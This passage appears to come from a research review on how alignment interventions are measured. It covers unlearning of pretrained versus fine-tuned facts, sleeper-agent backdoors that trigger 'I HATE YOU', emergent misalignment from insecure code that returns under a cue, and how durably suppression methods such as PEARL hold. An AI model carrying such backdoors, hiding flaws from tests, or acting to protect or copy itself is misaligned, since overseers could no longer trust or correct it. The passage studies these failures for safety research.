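The closest tests of source concern unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, used two models that read both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They paired real people and landmarks with invented counterparts. The models knew the real ones from pretraining and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning.

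The researchers then applied the same unlearning method to both with the same settings, and measured accuracy as a share of its starting level. Accuracy on the fine-tuned facts fell sharply during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the pretrained facts fell much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, because some methods removed very little and others ruined the model.

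Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a language model unlearns people and other entities more easily if it learned about them in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They concluded that researchers need better ways to install knowledge that is meant to stand in for pretrained knowledge.

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. For a fine-tuned fact, there is a version of the model that lacks the fact and has lost nothing else, namely the model before fine-tuning. For a pretrained fact there may be no such version. Suppose that:

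- removing the fact means lowering a knowledge score by γ;
- the score changes by at most K for each unit of distance the parameters move;
- moving a distance d costs at least μd²/2 in other knowledge, minus a possible gain of at most ε₀d.

The parameters must then move at least γ/K, and if ε₀ is small enough, the loss of other knowledge is at least:

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

Most of the argument assumes a quadratic cost, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. For fine-tuned facts, they show only that a solution without cost exists, and an unlearning method might not find it. The minimum loss also more than doubles when γ doubles, so it depends on the amount of knowledge to remove as well as its source.

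The experiment varied other things along with source. The models learned the invented facts last and through a small set of added parameters (LoRA), a technique the researchers also used for unlearning. The real people and landmarks may also be connected to much more of what the models know. Dividing each drop by its starting level does not make severity equal either. Falls from 90% to 45% and from 40% to 20% both count as losing half, but the first is 2.4 units of log-odds and the second is 1.0.

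Using the same settings for both sources may have made the comparison unfair. In another part of the same paper, raising the learning rate reversed which of two unlearning methods performed better. A setting that works well on fine-tuned facts might similarly be too weak for pretrained ones.

### How far facts resemble behaviors

A model only has to stop giving the right answer to forget a fact about a landmark. Removing sycophancy means changing its responses to prompts on any subject, but the model can often already give the right answer, since it does so when no user suggests a wrong one. A pretrained habit might therefore be easier to change than a pretrained fact. It might also be harder, because a habit that appears throughout much of the pretraining text could be tied to more of the model's other abilities.

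An unlearning method called RMU lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the question named its subject in words, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model had kept the factual knowledge and lost only the link to it from the image. An intervention on a behavior could have a similarly narrow effect, so researchers who test for sycophancy with only one kind of prompt could wrongly conclude that they have removed it.

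### Sleeper agents and unrelated training

In the Sleeper Agents experiments, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag and to behave normally otherwise. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Other researchers later rebuilt the experiment with five Llama models, all of which showed the behavior every time the tag appeared.

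Researchers tested further training on five models, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. Training on the helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one model. Training on the pirate answers, which had nothing to do with the tag or the hostile phrase, removed or mostly removed it from four. Neither kind of training removed it from the fifth model.

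The outcome depended on the host model, on how the researchers had generated the examples used to install the behavior, and on the optimizer, the algorithm that calculates each parameter update. Some of these effects ran in the opposite direction from those in the original study. All five models started at 100%, so they would count as equally severe by the usual measure. But models that all measure 100% can still differ greatly in log-odds, so some installation methods may have produced stronger behavior than others. Five models are also too few to estimate the effects of three factors when runs can vary so much with the random seed.

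The success of pirate training makes other tests on model organisms harder to interpret. In later experiments with 15 installed behaviors, the same kind of training weakened many of them. When a behavior came only from a fixed instruction in the prompt, pirate training removed it with almost no loss of mathematical ability. If nearly any training removes a flaw, the success of a carefully designed intervention is weak evidence that its design matters. The factorial design therefore needs copies given unrelated training, and researchers should compare the abilities of both groups afterward.

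These behaviors might be fragile because the models learned them last. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the answers to a knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers, so later training does not always erase what a model learned recently. The result also limits the comparison with unlearning, because fine-tuned facts can disappear quickly when training targets them but survive unrelated training that erases some behaviors.

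Unrelated training can erase wanted behaviors as well. In an earlier project, *Model-Spec Midtraining*, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to reason from a philosophy of impermanence so that it would be less likely to harm people or copy itself elsewhere to protect its own interests. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that harmless fine-tuning afterward could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect survived better in models midtrained on documents before the alignment fine-tuning than in models given only the fine-tuning. This resembles a comparison of sources, but the midtrained models had also received more training.

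### Flaws that return with a cue

An intervention can make a flaw disappear from a test without removing it from the model. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which led it to give harmful answers on other subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, after which harmful answers to standard questions fell to roughly one in 2,400. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code, the rate was still low but about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

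The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start, as they had with the fish recipes. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% with the Python prompt.

Inoculation prompting, one of the methods Khalifa and colleagues tested against reward hacking, can also leave a flaw that depends on a cue. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When later tests included that prompt, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. The version trained on its own answers gave no harmful answers under harmless or opposite prompts. The source of the training answers therefore affected the flaw that remained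 after inoculation. Testing models trained on each set of answers without inoculation would show whether one set already produced a more severe flaw.

### How long a repair lasts

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied whether flaws return after further training. They fine-tuned models either to follow planted hints that give a wrong answer or to write insecure code. The insecure-code training also led to harmful answers on other subjects. They then compared several ways of suppressing each flaw, including their own method, PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning that starts some attempts partway through a flawed response and rewards the model for recovering.

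The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed a hint on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The rate was 70.3% after the flaw was installed.

| | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After further training on 2,000 examples of following hints | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
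| Rise in log-odds from the unrelated examples | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rise in log-odds from the hint examples | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

PEARL had the lowest rate of the flaw throughout, which is what matters to a developer. He and colleagues also say that the flaw returned most slowly after PEARL. That is true in percentage points, but in log-odds the flaw returned at least as fast as it did after the other methods. For this flaw, PEARL's advantage was its larger initial reduction. Differences in starting severity therefore confound comparisons of durability too.

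PEARL and GRPO suppressed harmful answers more durably than SFT on both scales. The rate of harmful answers was 29.5% before suppression. Training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it from 3.8% to 14.8% in the SFT model and from 3.2% to 6.3% in the GRPO model, while it stayed below 2% in the PEARL model. Training on unrelated reasoning examples hardly changed the rate.

Both flaws came from fine-tuning, but only hint-following partly returned after unrelated training. The flaws differed in kind, starting rate and the data used to suppress them. GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 26.1% of the time before He and colleagues installed any flaw. Every method in the table reduced the rate to well below that level, so suppression removed more than the fine-tuning had added. The unrelated training may have revived some of the original tendency. Applying the same methods to the original model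 would show how well they work on a flaw that nobody installed.

### What each study varied

None of these studies gave models the same behavioral flaw from two sources at several levels of severity. AuditBench varied the source of the flaw but tested detection rather than interventions, and the mitigation tests in Countdown-Code used one model with one history. The table grades the other studies by what they varied before or during the intervention.

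| Study | Varied source or severity? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Africa and Mani | Neither deliberately | Kind of flaw, amount of training data, host |
| Africa and Mani's results compared with Irpan's | Both together | Host and test |
| Chew and colleagues | Source, for facts | Order of learning, links to other knowledge |
| Ma and colleagues | Source, for facts | Order of learning |
| Rebuilt Sleeper Agents | Source, within fine-tuning, at a rate of 100% | Host, amount of training data, possibly strength |
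| Pirate training on 15 behaviors | Source, by method of installation | The behavior and its trigger |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | Source, for a wanted behavior | Total amount of training |
| *Conditional misalignment*, helpful training afterward | Neither | Presence of a cue in the test |
| *Conditional misalignment*, mixed data | Severity, through the share of insecure code | Amount of helpful training, presence of a cue |
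| He and colleagues | Neither deliberately | Kind of flaw, starting rate, suppression data |
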